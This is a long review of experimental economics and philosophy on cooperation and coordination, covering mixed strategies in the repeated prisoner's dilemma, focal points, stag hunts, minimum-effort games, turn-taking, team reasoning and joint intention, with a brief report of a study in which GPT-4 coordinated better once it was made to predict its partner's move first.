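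Noise makes even the first kind of prediction harder. Cooperation rose more between b/c = 1.5 and b/c = 2, where it first becomes an equilibrium, than between 2 and 2.5. Based on risk dominance, it should have risen most between 2 and 2.5, because if players had to choose between Tit-for-Tat and Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat would be risk dominant at 2.5 but not at 2.

### Do people choose at random?

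Every strategy on these lists prescribes a definite move. A mixed strategy leaves some moves to chance, and Breitmoser argues that most people play one called Semi-Grim. After a round in which only one player cooperated, a Semi-Grim player is equally likely to cooperate whether she cheated or was cheated. A Tit-for-Tat player would cooperate if she had cheated and defect if she had been cheated, so if Breitmoser is right, most people do not reciprocate in the usual sense.

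The two views can fit the same data. In one treatment of the 2011 experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 55 percent of players used Tit-for-Tat, while Breitmoser estimated that 90 percent used Semi-Grim.

Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five strategies without any randomness match most play exactly: Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Grim, Tit-for-Tat and suspicious Tit-for-Tat. From the fifth supergame on, one of the five fits every choice a player made in 84 percent of supergames that lasted more than one round. But Semi-Grim players would often produce matching sequences too, which weakens this evidence. If two Semi-Grim players make the same opening choice, they repeat it in every later round. In a two-round supergame, every sequence that Semi-Grim can produce matches one of the five strategies.

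Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players build their own mixed strategies. In the main treatment, 124 people at Purdue University played 60 supergames with δ = 0.95. After ten supergames of ordinary play, they set their chance of cooperating, from 0 to 100 percent, for the first round and for each possible outcome of the previous round. This allowed about 10.5 billion strategies. The computer played the last 40 supergames for them, and they could revise their strategies once, halfway through.

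In the final stage, 67 percent of players had a mixed strategy, but nobody had built Semi-Grim. Even when Romero and Rosokha allowed each probability to differ by up to 25 percentage points, only 10 players came close to it without also resembling Grim. The most common mixed strategies were looser versions of Tit-for-Tat. A typical one cooperated 95 percent of the time after mutual cooperation, 60 percent after defecting against a cooperator, 25 percent after cooperating with a defector, and 10 percent after mutual defection.

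About 30 percent of players built exactly Always Defect, Grim or Tit-for-Tat. Strategies became less random over time, possibly because less random strategies tended to earn more. When players could revise their strategies, 48 made them less random and 24 made them more random.

Romero and Rosokha then estimated strategies from the moves the computer had made for these players. Using Breitmoser's list, they estimated Semi-Grim's share at 35 percent, although no player had built it. The estimate ignores the first round, so Semi-Grim can match players who open with either cooperation or defection. Semi-Grim also predicts the right move after mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which together preceded about 80 percent of choices, and its one adjustable probability can be fitted to the rest.

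The design may have encouraged randomness, because players set their rules with a slider on which 99 of the 101 positions were random choices. In two later treatments, players had to choose between a definite and a random rule before setting it, and their rules could depend on up to eight earlier rounds. Most strategies still contained some randomness, but more players built definite strategies with a longer memory. Players in the main treatment probably randomized partly because they couldn't express the rules they wanted.

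Written strategies also may not match how people behave when they choose each move themselves. In the ten supergames of ordinary play, Romero and Rosokha's players cooperated 35 percent of the time after being cheated. That fell to 12 percent in the last stage, when the computer followed their plans. Learning may explain part of the fall, but people may also be more erratic when they choose each move than when they plan ahead.

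In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024) reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of player: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Both types of cooperator play Semi-Grim but differ in how often they cooperate in round 1. The learning model in the previous section also predicted cooperation best when it used a version of Semi-Grim after the first round. Semi-Grim may therefore summarise average behaviour well even if few people would describe their own strategy that way.

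### Punishment among strangers

In all of these experiments, players keep the same partner for the whole supergame, so they can punish the person who deserves it. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, removed this advantage by putting people in groups of four and pairing them at random in every round, with δ = 0.95 and g = ℓ = 1/3. In the basic treatment, players saw only their current partner's move and did not know who the partner was.

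Cooperation can still be an equilibrium if everyone who sees a defection defects from then on. Suppose Ann cheats Ben in a group of four that also includes Carl and Dora. In the next round, Ann and Ben both defect. They have a one in three chance of meeting each other, in which case Carl and Dora notice nothing. Otherwise, one of them meets Carl and the other meets Dora, so the whole group has now seen a defection. On average, cooperation collapses completely in one and a half rounds. The threat is strong, but carrying it out means punishing people who have done nothing wrong.

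Eight sessions with 20 people each covered this treatment and three variations:

| What players could see or do | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| See only the current partner's move, without identities | High, and rising with experience |
| The same, but pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner | Significantly higher |
| See every move in the group, without identities | No improvement |
| See every member's identity and past moves | High |

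Information about the group helped people cooperate only when they could connect it to individuals. Without names, a player who learns that someone has defected can punish only their next partner, whoever that is. People were reluctant to do that, although in theory such indiscriminate punishment would have supported full cooperation in every treatment. Camera and Casari found that the average player tended to defect against those who had cheated her and mostly disregarded how a partner had treated others.

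## Coordinating without talking: obvious choices, safe choices and taking turns

A threat of punishment can keep two people cooperating only if they have the same pattern of play in mind. If one expects steady cooperation and the other is trying to take turns, the first will mistake the second's proposal for cheating. To study how people reach a shared pattern without talking, researchers often use coordination games instead of the prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, nobody gains by breaking a successful match. Matching can be hard because several outcomes are equally good, because the best one is risky to try for alone, or because the players prefer different ones.

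### Choices that stand out

In an informal test reported in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to call heads or tails, aiming to match a stranger's call. Of 42 people, 36 called heads. Two people drawn from this group would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they called at random. Heads was a focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to see that it does.

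People might also say "heads" because it comes to mind first. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) compared students who could give any answer they liked with students who earned money by giving the same answer as an unknown partner. The table shows the most common answer in each group.

| Question | Answering freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
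| Any day of the year | 25 December (6%) | 25 December (44%) |
| A boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |
| Any number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| A colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| A flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |

The students who wanted to match sometimes concentrated on the answer that was already the most popular, as with roses. With years and numbers, they moved to a different one. Many of the students were probably born in 1971, but 1990 was the current year for all of them. At most 8 percent of the free answers were 1990, so someone who merely guessed what an unthinking partner would write had no reason to choose it. The students seem to have looked for a rule that would single out one answer if both partners followed it.

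That inference has a weak point. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* discusses a later experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, who had people pick an option freely, guess what a picker had chosen, and try to match a partner. The paper questions whether free picks show what a player expects in a matching game, because even a player who thinks her partner is naive knows that the partner is playing a game and not just stating a preference. The experiment's results gave some support to simple guessing and some to team reasoning, in which players ask what would be best for the pair.

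*Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review, describes the basic finding as widely replicated. But partners can still often fail to match on a popular answer, because both have to give it. If 61 percent of people write 1990, two random partners both write it only 37 percent of the time.

Partners who meet repeatedly can do without a focal point. Suppose they have two options, neither of which stands out, and each match earns 1 point. They can choose at random until they happen to match and then repeat that choice, so that their first success becomes a precedent. If V is their expected total, they have a one in two chance of matching now and in every later round, for a total of 1/(1 − δ), and otherwise they start again if the game continues:

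V = ½ × 1/(1 − δ) + ½ × δV.

At δ = 3/4, V is 3.2 points out of a possible 4. Partners who kept choosing at random would expect only 2.

### A ten-cent difference

Schelling thought focal points would also work when two people disagreed about which outcome was best, since both would rather accept an unfavourable match than get nothing. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that focal points could fail even when the players' payoffs differed by very small sums.

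They first asked University of Chicago students to imagine choosing between the Sears Tower, then one of the best-known buildings in the world, and the AT&T Building across the street. When each player would get $100 for matching at either building, 90 percent chose the Sears Tower. When one player would get $101 at the Sears Tower and the other would get $101 at the AT&T Building, about 60 percent in each role chose the Sears Tower. With $110 in place of $101, about half did.

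These pilots involved no money, so Crawford and colleagues then paid people to choose between X and Y, with X the more salient label. They told both players that it was in their interest to match, and a mismatch paid nothing. The last column gives the chance that two randomly paired players would match, which is 50 percent if both flip coins.

| Pay for matching on X (player 1, player 2) | Pay for matching on Y | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Chance of a match |
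|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When the two partners' payoffs differed by ten cents, players coordinated less often than they would have by flipping coins, because most chose the option that was better for their partner. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the option that was better for themselves, and again they often failed to coordinate.

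Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal with a level-k model, in which people reason only a step or two ahead. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will choose X, her own favourite, with probability 0.52. Choosing X then earns player 1 an expected 0.52 × $5 = $2.60. If the difference is ten cents, Y earns 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45, so player 1 gives way and chooses X. If it is a dollar, Y earns 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so player 1 holds out for Y. Player 2 reasons the same way, so they fail to match in both cases.

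People may not think hard about their choices when only a few dollars are at stake. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, had 288 British students make a single choice between A and B for low, medium or high stakes. With equal prizes, the highest stakes helped players coordinate. The share choosing A was 85 percent when a match paid 50 pence, 83 percent at £5 and 98 percent at £15. With unequal prizes (£0.50 and £0.60, £5 and £6, or £15 and £18), the chance of a match stayed at about 50 percent, even though players at the highest stakes were risking at least £15 over a difference of £3.

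With unequal prizes, though, their players did not clearly favour either their own prize or their partner's, and choices in both roles looked random. Experiments in two countries, using different labels, have now found the loss of the focal point, but the explanation is less certain. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal prizes may stop people from noticing the labels, or make them doubt that their partner will act on them.

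These were all single encounters. Partners who expect to meet again can learn from a mismatch and take turns getting the better prize.

### Stag hunts: the best outcome and the safe one

In a stag hunt, the players agree on which outcome is best, but each needs assurance that the other will try for it. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 and a lone stag hunter gets nothing, choosing stag over hare gains a player 1 if the partner also hunts stag and loses 3 if not. A player must therefore be at least 75 percent sure that the partner will hunt stag. If a hare were worth only 1, the gain would be 3 and the loss 1, and 25 percent would be enough. Stag's basin of attraction, the range of beliefs about the partner that favor hunting stag, covers a quarter of all beliefs in the first game and three-quarters in the second, which makes stag risk dominant in the second.

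*The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2021) pooled eight earlier stag-hunt experiments and added a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. People chose stag more often when it was risk dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for that choice. The size of stag's basin of attraction explained part of the remaining variation. These results closely resemble those for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which weakens the contrast Dal Bó and Fréchette had drawn between that game and one-shot coordination games.

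People's choices in a stag hunt depend on more than how confident they need to be that their partner will choose stag. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck showed this in 2001 with three stag hunts that all required the same confidence. In each game, stag earned 45 points if the partner also chose it and nothing otherwise.

| Hare earns, if partner plays stag / hare | Gain from stag if partner plays stag | Loss from stag if partner plays hare | Confidence needed |
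|---|---|---|---|
| 35 / 40 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| 40 / 20 | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| 42 / 12 | 3 | 12 | 80% |

Groups moved towards hare more readily in games where a wrong choice lost more points, although a player who considers only whether stag is the better bet should treat all three games alike. This pattern fits learning from payoffs, since people notice a loss of 40 points sooner than one of 12.

### How large groups slide to the worst equilibrium

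The best-known failure of this kind comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students played a minimum-effort game, which works like a stag hunt with many hunters and seven levels of effort. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number).

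Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number, because going higher alone costs a player ten cents a step and going lower reduces the minimum. A player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

In the first round, 31 percent of the 107 players chose 7 and only 2 percent chose 1. Within a few rounds the minimum had dropped to 1 in all seven groups, and it stayed there. By the tenth round, 72 percent chose 1. The players had the same partners throughout, saw the minimum after every round and had no conflict of interest, yet as they repeated the game they moved toward the equilibrium that was worst for everybody.

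Group size accounts for much of this. If the only choices were 7 and 1, a player who chose 7 would earn 60 cents more than by choosing 1 if all the others also chose 7, and 60 cents less otherwise. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile if the chance that all the others choose it is at least one half. With one partner, a player needs to be 50 percent sure that the partner will choose 7. With 14 others who choose independently, a player must be 95 percent sure of each one, since 0.95 multiplied by itself 14 times is about one half. When van Huyck and colleagues later put some of the same students into fixed pairs, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7, even though the students had just been through the collapse in a large group. Pairs whose members changed every round did not settle in this way.

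Setting an example is worthwhile with a fixed partner. A player who chooses 7 when her partner chooses 1 gives up 60 cents in that round. If the partner follows, she earns 60 cents more in every later round than if both had stayed at 1. In a group of 15, choosing 7 achieves nothing unless all 14 others follow.

Crawford (1991) argues in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that traditional ways of choosing between equilibria do not explain the pattern. He attributes it to strategic uncertainty and proposes that players adapt to what they have seen. In a large group, someone is likely to start low, the others adjust downwards, and no player can raise the minimum again alone.

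Several changes have raised effort:

- Removing the cost of a high number led most players to choose 7. When van Huyck and colleagues brought the cost back, effort collapsed again, so a spell of high effort was not enough to protect it.
- Starting small can help. Experimenters have begun with pairs and slowly added members until there were 12. Some of these groups kept effort above the minimum without talking, provided that newcomers knew how the earlier rounds had gone.
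- Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) made two groups of seven compete. The group with the higher minimum earned its usual pay and the other earned nothing, with half pay for a tie. Effort rose. Merely telling each group how the other was doing did not have this effect.

### When an early round decides the rest

A convention can form around whatever a group happens to do first. *RES Easter School*, a set of lecture slides on behavioural economics, describes an experiment by John Van Huyck, Joseph Cook and Raymond Battalio in which players in groups of seven each chose an effort from 1 to 14. Their pay depended on their own effort and the group's median. The game had one equilibrium at 3 and another at 12, which paid nearly twice as much. Groups whose first median was 7 or less drifted down to 3, while groups that began at 8 or more climbed to 12.

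Omar Al-Ubaydli, an economist who studied precedent in a stag hunt for several players, points out that a group's history can predict its future without causing it. A group with many cautious members may choose the safe action in the first round and in every later round for the same reason, so the low groups may not have been stuck because of their history. The evidence from pairs also gives reason to doubt that history kept them low. Students who had learned to choose 1 in a crowd went up to 7 once they had a single steady partner, so a bad precedent did not keep them at 1 when the situation changed.

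### Taking turns

When players prefer different outcomes, they can share the gains if the game is repeated. In the battle of the sexes, if both players choose the same event, the one who prefers it earns 2 and the other earns 1. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ = 3/4, so it lasts four rounds on average. The pair could always go to the concert, or alternate between the concert and the match. If they alternate, the player whose favourite comes first expects a total of 2 + δ + 2δ² + δ³ + … = (2 + δ)/(1 − δ²), and the other expects (1 + 2δ)/(1 − δ²).

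| Expected total | Player whose favourite comes first | Partner | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Taking turns | 6.3 | 5.7 | 12 |

Alternation divides the same 12 points more evenly without increasing the total. It also requires no threat, because matching is the best reply in each round, so a player who expects the partner to alternate will want to alternate too. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the player whose turn it is to be exploited would always gain in that round by defecting.

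The hard part is starting, because nothing in the game says who goes first. Suppose both choose at random until they match, and that match decides whose favourite comes first. Call the expected total A for the player who wins this contest, B for the one who gives way, and V for a player before it is decided. If each holds out for her own favourite with probability q, neither can do better by changing q when holding out and giving way are worth the same:

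V = qδV + (1 − q)A = qB + (1 − q)δV.

Filling in A and B from the table gives the following.

| What the first match decides | Chance that a player holds out (q) | Chance of a match per round | Expected total before it is settled (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles for the whole game | 82% | 30% | 3.8 |
| Only who goes first | 56% | 49% | 4.8 |

If the first match fixes the roles, the players fight so long over the better one that each expects to earn less than the 4 points a permanent loser gets. If they will take turns instead, going first is worth only about half a point, so they stop fighting sooner and the pair is better off.

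This calculation assumes that both players already have alternation in mind. In practice, coordinating once can suggest two different conventions. After a night at the concert, a player who follows precedent goes to the concert again, while one who believes in taking turns goes to the match.

The player with the worse role has a reason to teach the other to take turns. Suppose the pair always goes to the concert, which she likes less. If she accepts this, she expects 4 points. If she goes to the match instead, she loses 1 point in the current round. If her partner understands and they alternate from the next round, starting with her favourite, she expects 0.75 × 6.3 ≈ 4.7 points in total. If her partner ignores her and she gives in, she expects 0.75 × 4 = 3. Going to the match is worthwhile if she thinks it has at least a 58 percent chance of working. If δ were below about 0.62, it would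 not be worthwhile even if it were certain to work.

In an experiment published in 2013, Timothy Cason, Sau-Him Paul Lau and Vai-Lam Mui examined whether people teach their partners to take turns. Pairs shared a resource with a better and a worse place, and did best together when they went to different places. Players had a new partner for each indefinitely repeated game. Pairs often took turns, whether the conflict over the better place was mild or severe. People who had taken turns successfully with an earlier partner were more likely to do so again and to teach the next partner. Teaching was more common when conflict was mild, which meant that the teacher gave up less and gained more. So turn-taking can spread through a group even when no two people play more than one repeated game together.

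Turn-taking was much rarer in Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemmas. His players needed a believable threat as well as a shared idea of whose turn it was, and the games were so short that they had little time to establish either.

A 2025 study of repeated games by Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues shows that coordination can depend on acting on what one expects of the partner. In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, tended to keep choosing its preferred option even against a program that alternated between the two. It could predict the program's moves when asked, but did not use the predictions. When the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate. They then had 195 people play against GPT-4, and pairs coordinated more successfully when the model predicted the person's move first.

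## Reasoning as a group: team reasoning, tacit agreement and joint intention

A player who can predict her partner's move can choose the best reply to it. Sometimes she has no grounds for a prediction, even though the right choice looks obvious. The simplest example is Hi-Lo, in which two people choose H or L at the same moment without talking:

| Hi-Lo | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
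| **L** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, give the example of a serve in doubles tennis. The server can aim wide or down the centre, and her partner has to prepare for one or the other. They lose the point if they choose differently, and they are twice as likely to win it if both choose wide as if both choose centre. More than 96 percent of people choose H in such a game, but a player who looks only for her own best reply cannot work out that she should:

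1. H is her best reply if her partner chooses it with probability at least 1/3. She therefore needs a reason to think that he is at least that likely to choose H.
2. He is in the same position, so he will choose H only if he has a reason to think that she is likely to.
3. To predict his choice, she must know what he expects her to do. That depends on what it is rational for her to do, which is the question she started with.

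The same reasoning is just as consistent with L, because two players who expect L from each other should both choose it.

The salience of H doesn't by itself give a player a reason to choose it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that a player has no reason to choose a salient option unless she expects her partner to choose it too. She also can't justify H by assuming that her partner is equally likely to choose H or L, which would give H an expected payoff of 1 and L an expected payoff of 1/2. If that reasoning were sound, her partner could follow it too and would choose H for certain, so the probability of 1/2 would be wrong. The puzzle remains even if each player values the sum of both payoffs, because this only doubles the value of the two equilibria to each player, from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2.

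### Three ways out of the circle

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that people sometimes ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". A team reasoner finds the combination of moves that is best for the pair and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the pair gets a total of 4 if both choose H, 2 if both choose L and nothing if their choices differ, so she chooses H.

In virtual bargaining, a theory by Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and colleagues, each player asks what the two of them would have agreed to do if they could have negotiated, and then does that. They would obviously have agreed on H, so each chooses H.

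The third answer keeps individual reasoning but limits its depth. In the simplest level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, and level-1 and level-2 players each choose the best reply to a player one level below them. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but its players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-1 player chooses H because its expected payoff against a random partner is 1, compared with 1/2 for L, and a level-2 player then chooses H as well. This approach avoids circular reasoning by having every player assume that her partner thinks less deeply than she does, which Colman and colleagues find implausible.

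All three answers lead to H, but they can lead to different choices in a stag hunt. In one version, two stag hunters earn 9 each, two hare hunters earn 7 each, and if they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 8. Against a random partner, stag earns 4.5 on average and hare 7.5, so a level-1 player hunts hare, and so do players at all higher levels. A team reasoner who trusts her partner to reason the same way hunts stag, and two people who could negotiate would presumably agree to do the same. Colman and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which 79 percent chose stag. Against partners like these, hare would have earned more on average (7.8 against 7.1), so those who chose stag were not simply choosing the best reply to how others behaved.

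Team reasoners need not ignore risk, though. In Bacharach's version, each player reasons as a team member only with some probability ω, which everyone knows. Suppose that anyone who doesn't team-reason hunts hare. If team reasoners hunt stag, the pair's expected total is

18ω² + 16ω(1 − ω) + 14(1 − ω)²,

which is more than the 14 from hunting hare together if ω is above 3/4. A player who considers only her own payoff would need to be at least 7/8 sure that her partner will hunt stag. Experienced players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate less when being cheated costs more, and Bacharach's theory can accommodate this. But it also becomes harder to test, because almost any level of caution fits some value of ω.

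### Games that separate the theories

Schelling described a game that distinguishes team reasoning from simple level-k reasoning. Two people each choose one of four cards, marked 10, 10, 10 and 9, and earn the number on the card if they pick the same one. The cards are shuffled separately for each player, so the players can't coordinate on a particular ten. A level-1 player assumes the partner chooses at random and picks a ten, which earns 10/4 = 2.5 on average, compared with 2.25 for the nine. A team reasoner picks the nine, because two people who both pick it are sure to earn 9 each, while two who both pick a ten match only one time in three and earn an average of 3.3.

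The mixed results in the previous section come from two experiments in *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010). One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported a cognitive hierarchy in which the lowest level follows its first inclination. In a choice between three tens and a nine, the nine seems to have been the most common pick, according to *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017).

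Level-k theory can still explain why players choose the nine if they see only two options, "a ten" and "the nine", and a level-0 player picks between these at random. The nine then has an expected payoff of 4.5 for a level-1 player, while a ten has one of only 1/2 × 1/3 × 10 = 1.7. Bardsley and Ule therefore looked for a game in which the two theories would make different predictions however players described their options. Each player chose a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers matched, both players earned that amount, and if not, both lost the larger of the two. The pair does best if both choose 10. Against a partner who chooses at random, choosing 10 loses an average of 8 units, while choosing 2 or 3 loses the least, at 5.2.

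The 44 participants in Amsterdam played once with a partner who chose freely and once with a partner whose number a computer drew at random. Of these, 28 chose 10 with the free partner, but only 6 did with the random one. Few chose 2 or 3 in either case, so they were not good at finding the best reply to random play. But 68 percent changed their choice between the two games, whereas someone who always treats her partner as random should choose the same number both times, even if she miscalculates.

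Players may have chosen 10 simply because it stands out, so in a second experiment Bardsley and Ule kept the same ten numbers but changed the payoffs to make the best match 7, 8 or 5, which players had to work out from a small mathematical puzzle. About half the players found and chose the best number in each version. Some also seemed cautious with a human partner. Of the 35 people who chose differently with a human than with a computer that always picked the best number, 26 went lower with the human.

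Team reasoning did less well when players' interests diverged. Colman and colleagues had 68 people at the University of Leicester play 12 games once each, without feedback. They included a fourth theory, strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which a player chooses as if her partner could foresee her move and would make the best reply to it. The table shows the first game, in which each player had three options.

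| Own choice | Own payoff if partner plays A, B, C | Theory that predicts it | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 0 | Stackelberg: the partner's best reply is A, which pays 3 | 37% |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | Level-1: the highest average, 2 | 41% |
| C | 2, 1, 2 | Team reasoning: if both play C, they earn 2 and 5, the highest total | 22% |

Two people who could talk first might well settle on A, which pays them 3 each, so the game does not distinguish Stackelberg reasoning from virtual bargaining. Virtual bargaining can still differ from team reasoning here, because a team reasoner who adds up the payoffs accepts 2 so that her partner can have 5, which she might not have agreed to in a negotiation.

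Four of the games had four options, each predicted by a different theory. Level-1 reasoning matched 46 percent of choices, team reasoning 27 percent, Stackelberg reasoning 18 percent and level-2 reasoning 9 percent. Random choice would give each theory 25 percent, so the figure for team reasoning is weak evidence that anyone used it. The level-1 figure may also overstate how many players used level-1 reasoning, because players most often said they wanted to avoid the worst payoff, which often leads to the same choice. Most players, 79 percent, reported using more than one kind of reasoning in the same game. A repeat with 59 new players gave nearly the same results.

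These findings are compatible with Bardsley and Ule's if people think as a team mainly when they win and lose together. Players did so in every outcome of the Amsterdam games, but not in the Leicester ones.

### Team reasoning or concern for the partner?

In games with unequal payoffs, a player who gives up something for the good of the pair may be reasoning as a team member or may just be generous. *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, a comment on two earlier experiments by Colman, Pulford and Rose, raises this objection to the first experiment, which used decomposable games. In these games, the effect of a player's move on each person's payoff doesn't depend on what the partner does. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 3. Cooperating then always raises their total by 2, so a team reasoner will cooperate, but so will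 someone who values both payoffs equally and never asks what "we" should do.

One reply is to use games in which both players always receive the same amount, as Bardsley and Ule did. In these games, concern for the partner cannot change how anyone ranks the outcomes, so it can't explain why people chose 10. But this reply does not extend to the prisoner's dilemma, where people may cooperate because they reason as a team, because they are kind, or because they are selfish and fear retaliation.

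Another reply is to measure whether people feel part of a group. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2023), in *Testing team reasoning*, had 632 people play online card games like Schelling's. They tried to create a sense of "we" in half of them, for instance by pairing people with the same nationality and political preference and letting one die roll decide whether both partners' winnings were tripled. This did not have the expected effect. People who felt closer to their partner made more of the choices team reasoning predicts, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation.

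In a second experiment, some people played with a friend and others with a stranger. Thom and colleagues classified 46 percent of those playing with strangers as using a team-reasoning strategy, but only 21 percent of those playing with friends. The researchers suggest that friends used what they knew about each other to predict each other's choices. So people who feel close don't necessarily reason as a group, and they may not need to do so to coordinate.

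### Tacit agreements over many rounds

Team reasoning does not determine which plan to follow when several are equally good for the group, which is common in repeated games. A pair of Grim players earns the same as a pair of Tit-for-Tat players if nobody makes a mistake, so a team reasoner knows to start by cooperating but not how to respond to a defection. *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) studied how partners choose between equally good agreements by watching each other.

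In their game, two people decided 30 times whether to press a button. In the simpler of two experiments, if only one pressed, that player earned 7 points and the other earned 3. If neither pressed, each earned 1, and if both pressed, each lost 1. Every player had a colour, red or blue, and before each round the computer rolled a coloured die that both could see. They could tacitly agree that the player whose colour came up would press, or that the other player would. They could also ignore the die and take turns.

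For each kind of round, such as red rounds or odd-numbered ones, the researchers' model keeps a tally v that rises by 1 when the partner presses and falls by 1 when the partner does not. A player who considers only the die colours presses with probability 1/(1 + exp(wv)), where w is the weight she gives to colour. With w = 0.5, her chance of pressing on the next blue round falls from 50 to 18 percent if her partner has pressed on all three blue rounds so far.

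When fitted to each of the 126 players, the model predicted 74 percent of choices, compared with 60 percent for a model that repeats moves that have succeeded before. The share of pairs in which exactly one player pressed rose over the game. Of the 29 pairs whose players followed matching patterns for most of the game, 9 used the colours, 9 took turns, and 11 had one player who always pressed and another who never did.

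It is hard to imagine both players agreeing to the last pattern. The model contains no imagined negotiation, so it would also fit people who just learn and respond to their partner's habits. Le Pargneux and colleagues did not compare the model with level-k. The experiment shows that partners can settle on a convention without talking, but it is weak evidence that they do so by virtual bargaining.

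### What makes an intention joint?

Once two people have found a plan, they still have to stick to it and adjust to each other as they carry it out. *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body* (Blomberg, 2021) compares the main philosophical accounts of the state of mind this requires.

For Michael Bratman, Sally and Tim have a joint intention to go for a walk if each intends that they walk together, and intends this to happen through both of their intentions and through detailed plans that mesh. Plans mesh if they can be carried out together. If Sally wants to go by the river and Tim doesn't mind where they go, their plans mesh. If Sally drags Tim to the river against his will, she bypasses his plans, and the walk is no longer cooperative.

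In Margaret Gilbert's account, Sally and Tim make a joint commitment to intend the walk "as a single body". It is enough for one to ask "Shall we?" and the other to say "Sure". Each then has obligations to the other, and neither can cancel the commitment alone.

Blomberg objects that Bratman's account demands too much. It requires Sally to have intentions about Tim's intentions, yet young children seem to cooperate without such complicated thoughts. He argues that it is enough for each person to act as part of a single, properly functioning body, whose parts normally work together towards one goal.

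Some accounts based on team reasoning propose that people acting together think of themselves as parts of a single agent. That would not be enough to rule out one person forcing another, since a company can act as an agent while some employees force others to do their part. Similarly, two people moving a table may both want what is best for the pair but disagree about how to carry it, and one may shove the other into place. Blomberg's proposal excludes this as long as each assumes that they share the same goal and the same view of the best way to reach it. If that assumption is false, one may still force the other by mistake.

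Suppose that halfway through the walk, Sally goes home without a word. The accounts imply different things about what has happened:

| Account | What Sally's leaving means |
|---|---|
| Level-k | Tim predicted her behaviour wrongly. |
| Team reasoning | She has stopped thinking as part of the pair, or believes that leaving is best for both. |
| Virtual bargaining | She has broken a tacit agreement if they would have agreed to give notice before leaving. |
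| Bratman | She has dropped her own intention, so the joint intention has ended. |
| Gilbert | The commitment still stands, because she can't end it alone, and Tim has a right to complain. |
| Blomberg | Combined with Gilbert's account, Tim has the same right to complain; combined with team reasoning, he was wrong to assume they still shared a goal. |

### Sticking to a shared goal

Children seem to feel bound by a joint activity from an early age. In *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals* (Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello, 2012), pairs of children aged two and a half or three and a half worked an apparatus together for rewards. One child got her reward early, but her partner could get his only if she kept working. The older children readily kept helping, while the younger ones did not, although a second study confirmed that children of that age understood the task. The older children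 were less ready to help when they had not been collaborating, which suggests that they were not just being kind, though they may also have grown to like a child they had worked with. Vasil and Tomasello (2022) attribute such commitment to a feeling of being a "we" that acts as one.

It is harder to tell why children keep a promise. Preschoolers who promise an adult that they will keep cleaning do so for longer, but Winter and Tomasello (2024) point out that the children may fear punishment if they stop.

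Adults sometimes stick to a goal even when changing it would save effort. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*) had people move across a grid towards one of two equally good destinations, with a bonus for taking few steps. After people had set off towards one, an unexpected drift put them closer to the other. In earlier work with this task, most people continued to their original destination. Cheng and colleagues found that people persisted more when another person or a computer-controlled player was playing on the same screen, or when someone sat in the room reading a book. They suggest that commitment may have developed because it makes people predictable to their partners. But the goals in this experiment were individual, and people may also have wanted to look decisive.

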